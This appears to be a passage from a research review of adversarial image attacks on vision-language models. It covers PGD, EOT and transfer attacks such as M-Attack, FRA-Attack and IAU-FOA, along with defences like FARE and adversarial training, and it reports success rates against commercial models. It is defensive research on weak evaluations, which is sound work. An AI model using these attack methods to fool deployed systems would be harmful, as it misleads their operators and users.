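Nasr and colleagues note that skilled people often outperform automated attacks on text, but that algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, break image defences far more effectively than people can. Nobody can usefully adjust hundreds of thousands of pixel values by hand. Someone still has to decide what the algorithm should optimise, though, and that decision accounts for the difference between 36% and 12% accuracy for LLaVA on A-OKVQA. When the attack consists of words written in a picture, the attacker has to search over wording again, so human testers are likely to be as useful as they are for text.

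### When is an adaptive test strong enough?

More recent papers on image defences do include adaptive attacks, but these can be weak too. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) proposes a defence that needs no training and asks many questions about the same image.

1. A language model that can't see the image rewrites the user's question in five ways.
2. It splits each version into three simpler questions, for instance about an object's shape or position.
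3. The model under attack answers all 15 questions about the image.
4. The language model combines each group of three answers into one, and the majority among the resulting five answers wins.

Because the questions vary at random, an attack computed for one wording may not work on others. Xu and colleagues therefore used EOT to average the loss over different paraphrases, sets of simpler questions, or both. The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ImageNet-D (computer-generated pictures of objects) and VQA-v2 (questions about photographs).

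| Attack | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQA-v2, no defence | VQA-v2, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 2/255 | 25% | 57% | 45% | 75% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 17% | 54% | 39% | 72% |
| EOT over paraphrases | 20% | 53% | 41% | 72% |
| EOT over simpler questions | 23% | 55% | 40% | 70% |
| EOT over both | 21% | 54% | 42% | 74% |

Accuracy with PDA falls by at most 5 points under the adaptive attacks. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence doesn't depend on a mismatched attacker. They were right to test this, and many papers don't, but several of the results suggest that the attacks were weak.

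The clearest sign is that the undefended model still answers 39% of the VQA-v2 questions correctly at 8/255, only 6 points fewer than at a quarter of that budget. With the same 8/255 budget, Wang and colleagues' answer attack cut MiniGPT4's accuracy on A-OKVQA to 0.96% when the model answered without reasoning. The models and questions differ, but an attacker with full access to an undefended model should usually be able to push accuracy well below 39%. If the attack can't break the undefended model, its failure against PDA is weak evidence that the defence works.

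The EOT results support the same conclusion. The attacks designed for PDA lowered the undefended model's accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, to as little as 20% on ImageNet-D compared with 25%. Ordinary PGD was computed directly against the undefended model and should have been at least as good at breaking it, so it probably hadn't found the most damaging images, perhaps because it ran for too few steps. Averaging over both kinds of randomness worked no better than averaging over one, although it matches the real defence more closely. The attacker may have used too few random samples to get a reliable gradient. Xu and colleagues don't state the number of samples, steps or restarts, so readers can't check either explanation.

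Simple image processing also undid much of the damage. JPEG compression alone raised accuracy under attack from 25% to 51% on ImageNet-D and from 45% to 68% on VQA-v2. It achieved about four-fifths of PDA's improvement in each case, even though it ignores the question. The attacked images seem to have been fragile, and the attacker hadn't planned for compression.

Part of PDA's improvement is also unrelated to attacks. On unaltered ImageNet-D images, it raised accuracy from 62.5% to 75.8%, a gain of 13 points, compared with 32 points under attack. The 19-point difference is a better estimate of its protection against this particular attack. On VQA-v2, accuracy without an attack barely changed, so nearly all of the gain was in accuracy under attack.

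A stronger test could target the vision encoder. All 15 questions rely on the same image, so rewording the question may not help if an attacker makes the encoder's features for a T-shirt resemble those for jeans. In the white-box tests that Xu and colleagues report, the attack optimises against the model's answers rather than its image features. Their results support using PDA against ordinary PGD at small budgets, but it is uncertain how well PDA would resist a strong adaptive attacker.

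### How to recognise a weak attack

Researchers can't prove that they have found the strongest attack, but they can look for signs that theirs is weak. The following checks would help with any model that reasons about images.

- Run more steps. If accuracy is still falling when the steps run out, the reported figure is too high. Researchers should keep doubling the number of steps until accuracy stops changing.
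- Restart from several random points. Wang and colleagues used one starting point per image and did not return to an image after a failure.
- Try several losses. For a reasoning model, these should include losses that target the answer, the reasoning and the length of the reasoning, as well as the features of the vision encoder. Researchers should then report how many images survive every loss and every restart.
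- Attack fresh reasoning. The attacker should regenerate the chain of thought often and average over several chains, and should use the same reasoning effort as the final test. Otherwise the attack may work only on text that the model never writes again.
- Break the undefended model first. If the attack leaves it with substantial accuracy, the researchers should fix the attack before they test a defence.
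- Increase the budget. Every image that is allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a well-run attack should never get weaker as the budget grows, apart from small random variation.

The last check has a definite endpoint at a very large budget. No pixel value is more than 128 steps from 128, so with a budget of 128/255 the attacker can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey image without searching. The model then has only the text, so its accuracy can't be higher than with a blank image. An attacker who searches should push accuracy close to zero.

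If accuracy levels off above zero instead, either the attack is failing or the model is answering some questions without using the image. A test with a blank image distinguishes the two. Suppose a model scores 45% with a grey square and 60% under an attack with a budget of 128/255. The attack must be faulty, because that budget allows it to replace every image with the grey square, which would have lowered accuracy by another 15 points. If the model scores 45% in both tests, it may be answering those questions from the text alone.

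## How does more reasoning compare with training the model to resist attacks?

Developers can also train a model on altered images, which is called adversarial training. In the Attack-Bard results of McDonald and colleagues, this helped more than reasoning did. Reasoning raised ordinary LLaVA's accuracy on the attacked images to 44.5%, while the two versions with adversarial training scored 56.0% and 62.0% without reasoning. But the comparison probably favours training, because the attack targeted ordinary encoders such as CLIP. An encoder that differs from CLIP for any reason may escape some of the attack's effect.

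### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right output on images that an attacker has just altered. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, write the objective as

min over θ of max over δ of *L*( *f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y* ), subject to max |δ| ≤ ε

Here *x* is the image, δ the perturbation, *y* the correct output and θ the model's parameters. The attacker chooses δ to raise the loss, and the developer chooses θ to lower it. In practice, the two take turns:

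1. Run a few steps of PGD against the current model on a batch of images.
2. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the correct outputs.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss.
4. Move to the next batch and attack the updated model.

Adversarial training has to restart the attack after each parameter update, because a perturbation that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones. Every PGD step needs another pass through the network, and Wang, Xie and colleagues say this often adds 5 to 10 times more compute. Developers therefore have to decide how much of the model to train this way.

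### Training only the vision encoder

The cheapest option leaves the language model alone. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced a method called FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's vision encoder φ to minimise

max ‖ φ(*z*) − φ_org(*x*) ‖², subject to max |*z* − *x*| ≤ ε

where φ_org is a frozen copy of the original encoder and *z* is the altered image. The Attack-Bard attack pushes an image's features away from their original position, and FARE trains the encoder to keep them there. It needs no labels. As the loss approaches zero, the new encoder also gives the original features for unaltered images, so developers can insert it into an existing LLaVA without retraining anything else.

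An earlier method, TeCoA, instead trained the encoder to match altered images with the names of ImageNet's classes. According to Schlarmann and colleagues, this distorts the features of anything outside those classes. TeCoA's loss also depends only on the direction of the feature vector, so training can arbitrarily change the vector's length, which LLaVA also uses.

FARE took two passes through ImageNet with 10 PGD steps per image, about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. On VQAv2, ordinary LLaVA answered 74.5% of questions correctly on clean images and none under attack at 4/255, so the attack was strong enough to break an undefended model. With a FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA scored 68.3% on clean images and 30.5% under the same attack. With one trained at 2/255, it scored 71.7% and 23.0%. Training at 4/255 instead of 2/255 raised accuracy under attack by 7.5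 points and lowered it on clean images by 3.4.

In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this loss by attaching a small language model to the encoder during training. They trained the combined model to prefer its description of the clean image over its description of the attacked one, then transferred the encoder to LLaVA. At the same budget, LLaVA with this encoder scored 70.0% on clean images and 32.4% under attack, each less than 2 points above its score with FARE. Malik and colleagues found AdPO about as limited as FARE when they used a stronger attack.

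### Training from the start

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet makes an encoder overfit to those images, so they trained one from scratch on about 5.8 billion image-caption samples from the web. During training, the attacker altered each image to match the wrong caption, and the encoder learned to match it with the right one. To save compute, most of the training used small images and two PGD steps. Only the last stage used full-size images and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

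They then trained the assembled LLaVA on altered images too, in a stage called adversarial instruction tuning. PGD changes the images to make the model predict the wrong next word, and the model learns to predict the right one anyway. They call the result Δ²LLaVA, and the version tuned at 8/255 is the Delta2-LLaVA in the Attack-Bard results.

Malik and colleagues' best model keeps the vision encoder fixed during adversarial tuning, although they call their approach end-to-end. They took an encoder that other researchers had pretrained on attacked image-caption pairs, then trained the projection and the language model on images altered at 4/255. The table shows both teams' accuracies, with the attack at 8/255. Wang, Xie and colleagues used VQAv2, while Malik and colleagues averaged over four sets of questions.

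| Version of LLaVA | Wang, Xie and colleagues, clean | Attacked | Malik and colleagues, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 71.5% | 0.0% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE encoder | 66.4% | 20.7% | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder pretrained on attacked images | 74.8% | 41.1% | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial instruction tuning | 69.5% | 52.4% | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Pretraining on attacked images roughly doubles accuracy under attack compared with FARE. The encoder of Wang, Xie and colleagues is larger than FARE's, which could explain their unusually high clean accuracy and part of their gain. But when Malik and colleagues compared encoders of the same size, accuracy under attack still rose from 14.2% to 25.9%. Their pretrained encoder learned from far more images than FARE's fine-tuning used, so they can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its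 variety.

Adversarial instruction tuning works only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, clean accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5% and accuracy under the strong attack remained at zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the same thing and report that the model collapsed.

The two teams disagree about whether to keep training the encoder during this stage. Malik and colleagues found that doing so lowered their captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, probably because it damaged features that were already robust. Wang, Xie and colleagues gained robustness while training the encoder, but they trained it at a twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest of the model.

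### Does reasoning help more once the encoder is robust?

McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning and adversarial training work best together. In October 2025, they hypothesized that extra computation at the time of use adds more robustness when a model's training data more closely resemble the components of the attacked data. A reasoning model can defend itself by following an instruction, such as "ignore any text in the image", or the implicit instruction to name the object despite some noise. An attack that ruins the image features leaves the model with nothing reliable to apply the instruction to, but a model trained on similar perturbations may still be able to follow it.

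The hypothesis predicts that robust models will stay ahead of less robust ones and also gain more from each increase in reasoning, which McDonald and colleagues describe as the rich getting richer.

The experiment closest to current reasoning models used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned its vision encoder with FARE for 4,500 steps, with 24 images per step and a budget of 12/255, and added a loss term to preserve performance on clean images. On Attack-Bard's altered images, thousands of extra reasoning tokens barely helped the ordinary version but significantly improved the robust version's accuracy. For a picture of a weevil that the ordinary version got wrong, the robust version mentioned the insect's snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens and answered correctly.

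This is good evidence that reasoning is more useful when the encoder preserves the information that reasoning needs, but weaker evidence that reasoning counteracts an attack. McDonald and colleagues report the model's clean accuracy only with a single reasoning token, so their results don't show whether more reasoning improves accuracy more on attacked images than on clean ones.

Their other training runs also complicate the prediction. Versions trained with smaller budgets, such as 4/255, were more accurate on attacked images with one reasoning token but gained less from additional reasoning. Under the rich-get-richer hypothesis, these versions should have gained the most. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the improvement that reasoning could have. That is plausible, and these versions' lower clean accuracy may also have limited their gains. But if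 a robust model can gain either a lot or very little from reasoning, the hypothesis needs to specify in advance which to expect.

The choice of images is also a problem, because the Attack-Bard perturbations had no measurable effect on Delta2-LLaVA. Without reasoning, it scored the same on the clean and attacked images. The perturbations seem to transfer very poorly to its encoder, but other attacks do work on the model. In the tests of Wang, Xie and colleagues, a perturbation computed against it at half the budget lowered its VQAv2 accuracy from 69.5% to 52.4%. So when reasoning raised Delta2-LLaVA's accuracy on the attacked Attack-Bard images by 11 points, it was mostly helping with photographs on which the attack had little effect.

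A fairer test would compute new perturbations against each version of the model, including its reasoning, using the same perturbation budget and number of attack steps. Researchers could then compare the ordinary model with more reasoning, the robust model with less reasoning, and the robust model with more reasoning.

### What the white-box tests measured

McDonald and colleagues computed attacks against each model they tested, but those models don't reason at length. In one experiment, they asked the model for one word describing an object's shape, colour or texture, while the attacker tried to force a wrong answer, such as "cube" for a football. To represent extra computation, they gave the model a sentence such as "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", repeated up to five times, and told it to trust the text if it conflicted with the image.

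The table shows the average number of PGD steps the attacker needed across four images, with three questions about each. Each attack ran for at most 100 steps.

| Model | 16/255, no text | 16/255, five repeats | 64/255, no text | 64/255, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | No success | No success | 25.4 | 63.2 |

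The pattern fits the hypothesis. With the repeated sentence, the attacker needs about 38 more steps against Delta2-LLaVA at 64/255, but only one to three more against the other two models. FARE-LLaVA, which was trained at 2/255, benefits more at 16/255, where the altered images are closer to its training images. Its average rises there from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. Both averages have standard errors of about 7 steps, so the increase is uncertain by itself, but a similar increase appeared in a second run with slightly different wording.

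The repeated sentence is a poor substitute for reasoning, however, because it contains the correct answer. A model can resist the attack by reading the text and ignoring the image, and the prompt tells it to do that when the two conflict. About two-thirds of Delta2-LLaVA's gain at 64/255 came from including the sentence once. McDonald and colleagues inserted random tokens to check whether any extra text would have the same effect. On the one image and question they tested, this raised the number of steps for Delta2-LLaVA from 15.5 to 27.5, with large swings in between. Length alone may therefore account for a small part of the benefit, but the content matters more.

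Operators also can't tell from the number of steps how often the model will be right. Suppose an attack always succeeds after 25 steps without the extra text and after 63 with it. An attacker who runs 100 steps will succeed every time in both cases, so accuracy under attack is 0% with or without the defence, which only adds a little to the attacker's computing time. To show that a defence changes the outcome, researchers need to report how many attacks still fail after enough steps for the success rate to level off.

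Even successful attacks are hard to interpret at a budget of 64/255. A red value of 120 can move anywhere from 56 to 184, which is enough to redraw parts of a picture. The successful attacks on Delta2-LLaVA visibly turned the round ball into something like a cube, and the cube had to be more convincing when the prompt included the sentence. If the altered picture shows a cube, "cube" is a reasonable description. As with the CIFAR10 images that people no longer recognised, someone would have to check what each picture shows before counting the model's answer as a failure.

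### A search that may have been too coarse

McDonald and colleagues set the PGD step size to 0.1 without saying what scale they used. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each step moves a value by 25.5/255, which is more than the entire 16/255 budget.

A red value of 120, for example, may range from 104 to 136. A step up reaches 145.5, which the projection brings back to 136. A step down from there gives 110.5, another stops at the lower limit of 104, and a step up from 104 gives 129.5. A search that starts at the original value can reach only those four values from the first step on. At 8/255, another budget tested, one step is wider than the whole permitted range, so each value can only jump between its two limits.

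The step size of 0.1 may be reasonable if it applies to pixel values after CLIP's usual preprocessing has rescaled them, because it would then correspond to about 7/255 on the original scale. When the perturbation limit is 64/255, the step size is acceptable on either scale.

A coarse search can defeat a fragile model, as it did with LLaVA in about six steps, but it is more likely to miss the few perturbations that work on a robust one. This could exaggerate the difference between the models. Step size probably doesn't fully explain Delta2-LLaVA's resistance at 16/255, though. Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked the same model at that budget with 5,000 iterations of a method that adjusts its own step size, and forced it to produce a chosen sentence in only 2 of 60 attempts. A whole sentence is harder to force than a single word, so it would still be worth repeating the one-word attack with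 smaller steps.

The other white-box experiment has a different weakness. The image contained the words "You are too stupid. I will not answer anymore", and PGD altered it further to make the model repeat them. McDonald and colleagues tested whether telling the model to ignore text in the image would help. They measured the attacker's loss on the target sentence after 300 steps. A higher loss means the model is less likely to produce the sentence. The instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for Delta2-LLaVA and barely changed it for FARE-LLaVA. The attack on ordinary LLaVA succeeded.

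But this benefit appeared only when the researchers started the model's answer with a correct description of the image. Without that description, the instruction didn't help any of the models. With random tokens in its place, Delta2-LLaVA's loss rose only from 11.3 to 12.3. The attack on Delta2-LLaVA had also failed without the instruction, so the higher loss didn't stop any attack in this test that would otherwise have succeeded. The result is also hard to apply to a reasoning model, which would have to produce the correct description itself from the attacked image.

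### Can a small robust model do better than o1?

McDonald and colleagues also ran their description test on the two robust versions of LLaVA, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeling each image from the model's description. Using a robust model's description, Claude at low reasoning effort labeled the attacked images more accurately than OpenAI's o1-v at its highest effort, which got about 61% right.

For the attacked picture of the American coot, whether more reasoning helped depended on the description. FARE-LLaVA described the bird as a black duck, and Claude answered "drake" at both levels of effort. Delta2-LLaVA described "a black bird, possibly a duck", and Claude answered "redshank" at low effort and "American coot" at high effort. Claude could reason to the right label from a less specific but more accurate description, but not from one that named the wrong bird.

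For these images, the comparison suggests that reliable image features matter more than extensive reasoning. It doesn't show that the small model would be harder for a determined attacker to fool. Both robust encoders had an advantage because the attack was designed for ordinary encoders, and nobody computed new perturbations against either system. The two systems differ in their language models and prompts as well as their encoders. A more informative experiment would test the same reasoning model with an ordinary encoder and then a robust one, attacking each version separately. The InternVL experiment does the first part.

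### What adversarial training costs

Reasoning usually raises accuracy on clean images, while adversarial training often lowers it, especially on tasks that involve reading text. In tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, ordinary LLaVA answered 46.1% of TextVQA questions correctly, compared with 27.1% for a version with a FARE encoder and 38.9% for Delta2-LLaVA. A model that misreads a label may reach a wrong answer even if its reasoning is correct. The FARE version also did worse on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there. It scored 77.8, compared with 83.0 for Delta2-LLaVA and 85.9 for ordinary LLaVA.

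Whether these losses are worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks occur. If a share *q* of images are attacked:

overall accuracy = (1 − *q*) × clean accuracy + *q* × attacked accuracy

On Attack-Bard, ordinary LLaVA with reasoning scored 82.0% on clean images and 44.5% on attacked ones, while Delta2-LLaVA with reasoning scored 72.5% and 73.0%. Delta2-LLaVA is therefore more accurate overall only if more than a quarter of the images are attacked. In the figures from Malik and colleagues, a stronger attack reduces the ordinary model's accuracy to zero, and the model with adversarial instruction tuning is more accurate overall once about 14% of images are attacked. Both calculations treat all mistakes as equally harmful. An attacker will choose the images where a mistake does the most damage, so training may be worthwhile at much lower attack rates.

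The two approaches also need extra compute at different times. Pretraining the encoder in *Double Visual Defense* took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, and the final tuning took a day and a half on 32 graphics processors. FARE needs far less compute for training. Once trained, a robust encoder takes no more compute to run than a standard one of the same size, whereas reasoning uses extra tokens on every image, including the harmless ones.

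Training also protects best against perturbations similar to those in the training data. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to make models produce one of six chosen sentences, using ten images for each sentence. The attack never succeeded at 4/255 against the model with a FARE encoder, which had been trained at that budget, but it succeeded 65% of the time at 16/255. The result at 8/255 is disputed. Wang, Xie and colleagues report a success rate of 1.7% after 5,000 iterations, while Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks on FARE became largely successful after 10,000. Malik and colleagues also used different images and target sentences and a higher-resolution version of FARE, so the number of iterations may not fully explain the difference. Still, we can't safely claim from the 1.7% figure that FARE resists targeted attacks at 8/255.

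### Newer models that process images more deeply

Most of this evidence comes from models with LLaVA's design. Many newer models instead feed visual features into several layers of the language model or process images and text together from the first layer. *FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacked 18 open models with different designs. None had received adversarial training, so the results show what such training would have to prevent, but not how well it would work.

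The researchers used a budget of 8/255 and counted only questions that each model had answered correctly before the attack. One attack pushed the encoder's features away from those of the original image. Another raised the loss on the correct answer. A third, called MANTIS, focused on the first token where the right answer and a chosen wrong answer differ. The table gives average success rates.

| Design | Attack on encoder features | Attack on the whole answer | MANTIS |
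|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and projection (4 models) | 45.2% | 69.0% | 88.8% |
| Joint training, image enters once (7 models) | 40.7% | 54.2% | 73.7% |
| Image used throughout (7 models) | 16.5% | 39.8% | 56.8% |

Attacking only the encoder's features works poorly on the third group, but an attack that targets the answer still succeeds more than half the time. FARE trains against the perturbation that moves the features furthest, which may not be the one most likely to change the answer. Adversarial instruction tuning trains against attacks that target the answer, so it might suit these models better. No one has tested this on the models in the audit.

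The success of the encoder attack seems to depend more on the model family than on the depth at which image and text are combined. All the Qwen models from Qwen2-VL onward resisted the attack well, with success rates of 9% to 19%, although three of them belong to the second group. The Gemma models were much more vulnerable in both groups, at 38% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues describe a design without a separate vision encoder as a theoretical fourth level, which none of the 18 models in their audit reaches.

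They also tested changes too large for a small pixel budget. An image editor added a wrong answer in a style that matched the picture, such as a note on a chart. This succeeded 28.2% of the time against the third group, about twice as often as an obvious banner. They then used a black patch to cover the added text in 100 natural images on which Qwen3-VL-8B had failed this test. The model answered correctly in 98 cases, so it could still interpret the rest of the picture. FARE and *Double Visual Defense* train encoders to keep their features stable under small pixel changes, which doesn't teach a model to reject a clearly written false statement.

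## What do attacks on commercial models show?

The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their models' parameters, so most outside tests of these models use transfer attacks. The attacker usually alters a photograph using several public vision encoders, then gives it to the commercial model. The attack succeeds if the model describes a different image that the attacker chose as the target. If the model describes the original photograph, it may be robust, or its encoder may differ from the public ones.

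### How much depends on the attacker

Yuan and colleagues weakened their FRA-Attack in several ways and tried each version on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives average success rates across the three models on 100 image pairs.

| Version of the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Three encoders, 300 steps, budget of 16/255 | 60.0% |
| One encoder instead of three | 14.3% |
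| 50 steps instead of 300 | 29.0% |
| Budget of 8/255 | 28.3% |
| Budget of 4/255 | 4.0% |

The commercial models are the same in every row. A researcher who used only one encoder would have seen the attack fail about 86% of the time and could easily have concluded that the models are robust.

The 4% result at the smallest budget also doesn't show that a commercial model would withstand an attacker who had its parameters. Attackers with full access to ordinary LLaVA reduced its accuracy to zero at 4/255. The two results aren't directly comparable, because planting a chosen description is harder than causing a wrong answer of any kind.

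Running a white-box attack for longer can reveal that it was too weak, but this check isn't reliable for transfer attacks. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested their attack, IAU-FOA, on six commercial models. The average success rate rose from 69.5% after 100 steps to 85.5% after 300, then fell to 82.5% after 400. Extra steps may fit the image more closely to the public encoders without making it work better on other models. A success rate that has stopped rising therefore shows only that this method has stopped improving.

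### Better attacks on the same model

Since 2025, researchers have improved transfer attacks mainly by making the altered image depend less on the quirks of any one encoder. M-Attack (2025) matches random crops of the altered photograph to random crops of the target instead of comparing whole images. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (February 2026) reports that even two heavily overlapping crops give almost unrelated gradients, so the successor it introduces, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from several crops at each step.

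Two more attacks followed in May 2026. FRA-Attack weakens the fine-grained parts of the gradient, which tend to be specific to one encoder. PRAF-Attack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026), starts from a coarse version of the target and adds detail later. It also matches features from the encoders' middle layers. IAU-FOA, from October 2026, varies the image's brightness and colour during the search, so that the perturbation has to work under a range of conditions.

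Three of these teams tested GPT-5.4 on 1,000 image pairs at a budget of 16/255, and each reran older attacks for comparison.

| Attack | Yuan and colleagues | Wang, Ma and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4% | 23.0% | 21.9% |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3% | 27.6% | 29.6% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| MPCAttack | Not tested | 38.3% | 39.0% |
| The team's own attack | 44.5% | 60.8% | 67.2% |

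Each older attack scores about the same on all three tests, so differences between the tests can't explain much of the rise from about 23% to 67%. GPT-5.4 looks fairly robust under M-Attack mainly because that attack is weak.

The table is less reliable for ranking the three new attacks because they did not all use the same encoders. FRA-Attack used three, all versions of CLIP, while PRAF-Attack and IAU-FOA also used DINOv2 and a small InternVL model. In the M-Attack-V2 paper, adding those two models raised the attack's success rate on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%.

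Researchers also have more reason to tune their own attack than a competitor's. Yuan and colleagues had a good reason to run M-Attack-V2 without the additional target images its designers use, since the other attacks aimed at only one target image. But this means the 37.9% result may understate what M-Attack-V2 can do.

### What happened to newer models

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five recent commercial models on 1,000 image pairs each. They compared IAU-FOA with the two strongest older attacks from their earlier tests.

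| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The differences between models are smaller under the stronger attack, IAU-FOA. GPT-5.6 Luna's attack success rate is 46 points lower than Gemini 3.7 Flash's under MPCAttack, but 26 points lower under IAU-FOA. Much of Luna's apparent advantage under MPCAttack therefore came from the choice of attack.

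The choice of attack can also change which model looks more robust. M-Attack-V2's success rate is 12 points higher on Claude Opus 5 than on Gemini 3.7 Flash, while IAU-FOA's is 6 points higher on Gemini. A buyer who compared the two using only one attack could choose the wrong model.

A later revision of *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* covers even newer models. M-Attack succeeded on 40% of image pairs against both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and on 85% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60%, 61% and 97%, respectively. Because the test used only 100 pairs, the rates for the two OpenAI models are each uncertain by nearly 10 percentage points either way.

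### Do extended-thinking versions resist better?

Yuan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They sent the same altered images to three commercial models, each with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers. The table shows how the attack success rate changed with thinking.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4% → 23.0% | 49.2% → 45.6% | 26.8% → 26.8% |
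| FOA-Attack | 27.3% → 27.7% | 51.3% → 51.1% | 30.9% → 34.7% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% → 38.8% | 64.5% → 66.7% | 47.5% → 45.4% |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5% → 46.1% | 76.8% → 74.0% | 50.8% → 51.0% |

Thinking lowered the success rate in five of the 12 comparisons, raised it in six and left it unchanged in one. The average change is zero. Most of the changes are within the 2 to 3 points by which results vary between random seeds.

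The average similarity between the model's description and the target also barely changed under FRA-Attack. It rose from 0.411 to 0.416 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.613 to 0.614 for Claude Opus 4.6, and stayed at 0.456 for Gemini 3 Flash. When success was defined more strictly, as a similarity above 0.9, the success rate for Claude rose from 12.1% to 15.0%. Its success rate at the usual threshold fell by about the same amount, so neither change is good evidence of an effect.

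Thinking could still have a small benefit. If we treat the standard and thinking results as separate samples of 1,000 pairs, the 95% interval for Claude's change under FRA-Attack runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of 1. The 7-point improvement that o1-v showed on Attack-Bard is at the edge of that range. For GPT-5.4, the interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 6.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs before reasoning begins. The results fit this explanation, but the models may also have had little to reason about, because the prompt was "Describe this image", which a model can answer well without several steps of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues leave visual question answering and multi-turn reasoning to future work. A better test would use questions that require several steps and record how many reasoning tokens each model used.

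M-Attack-V2 had a reported 98% success rate against OpenAI's o3, so a model with visual reasoning can be very easy to fool. The result doesn't show how the reasoning affected that rate, because the paper reports no matching result for o3 with less reasoning or for a similar model without it. The success rate without reasoning might have been 90% or 100%.

### Are newer models harder to fool?

Wang, Ma and colleagues found that newer commercial models resisted attacks better than older ones but were still vulnerable. M-Attack succeeded 68.1% of the time on GPT-4o but only 23.0% on the newer GPT-5.4. Their own attack, PRAF-Attack, narrowed the gap, with success rates of 92.5% and 60.8%. It also succeeded less often on Gemini 3.1 (70.2%) than on Gemini 2.5 (81.3%).

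Attacks on Claude, by contrast, succeeded more often against the newer model. PRAF-Attack succeeded in 69.2% of cases against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7. The four strongest older attacks also did 5 to 9 points better against Claude 4.7. Wang, Ma and colleagues conclude that updating a model doesn't guarantee better robustness, and note that several factors may explain the difference.

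Model size could be one such factor. Anthropic sells each generation of Claude in several sizes, and the published results list these two models without their sizes. Yuan and colleagues found that M-Attack succeeded 7 points more often against Claude Opus 4.6 than against the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the "4.6" model was a Sonnet and the "4.7" model an Opus, size alone could account for much of the gap.

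Jia and colleagues give full model names, and their results are also mixed. IAU-FOA succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 69.6% of cases, more than against any of the three GPT-5.6 models. It succeeded less often against Claude Opus 5 (75.6%) than against Claude Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but slightly more often against Gemini 3.7 Flash (81.2%) than against Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%).

Even a consistent improvement might not mean that a model has become more robust. If a developer replaces a CLIP-like encoder with a very different one, attacks computed on CLIP will transfer less well, but an attacker with the new encoder's parameters might fool it just as easily.

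The two kinds of test can rank open models very differently. FRA-Attack succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B in 80.6% of cases but against Gemma-3-27B in only 28.0%. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the vision encoders of open models directly, the Qwen models were much more robust than the Gemma models. The two attacks had different goals and budgets, so the results don't contradict each other, but a model's rank under one attack is weak evidence of its rank under the other. Developers could run both kinds of test on their own commercial models, since they have the parameters.

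### Why can't we rank rates from different papers?

M-Attack-V2 succeeded in about 38% of cases against GPT-5.4 when its competitors tested it, and in 60% against GPT-6 Astra when its designers did. The tests differed in several ways, any of which could have raised the second rate, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's newer model is much easier to fool. The designers used 100 image pairs instead of 1,000, took their target images from a different collection, and included the additional target images that Yuan and colleagues had left out. They also used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, while Yuan and colleagues and Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o.

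The choice of image pairs alone can change an attack's score by about 10 points. On six commercial models, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on 100 pairs and 75.0% on 1,000. M-Attack-V2 fell from 63.8% to 53.7% between the same two sets, and MPCAttack fell from 69.0% to 58.9%. The 100 pairs were probably easier to attack. Jia and colleagues chose IAU-FOA's settings using sets of 100 pairs, but tuning too closely to those images wouldn't explain why the other two attacks also scored higher on the smaller set.

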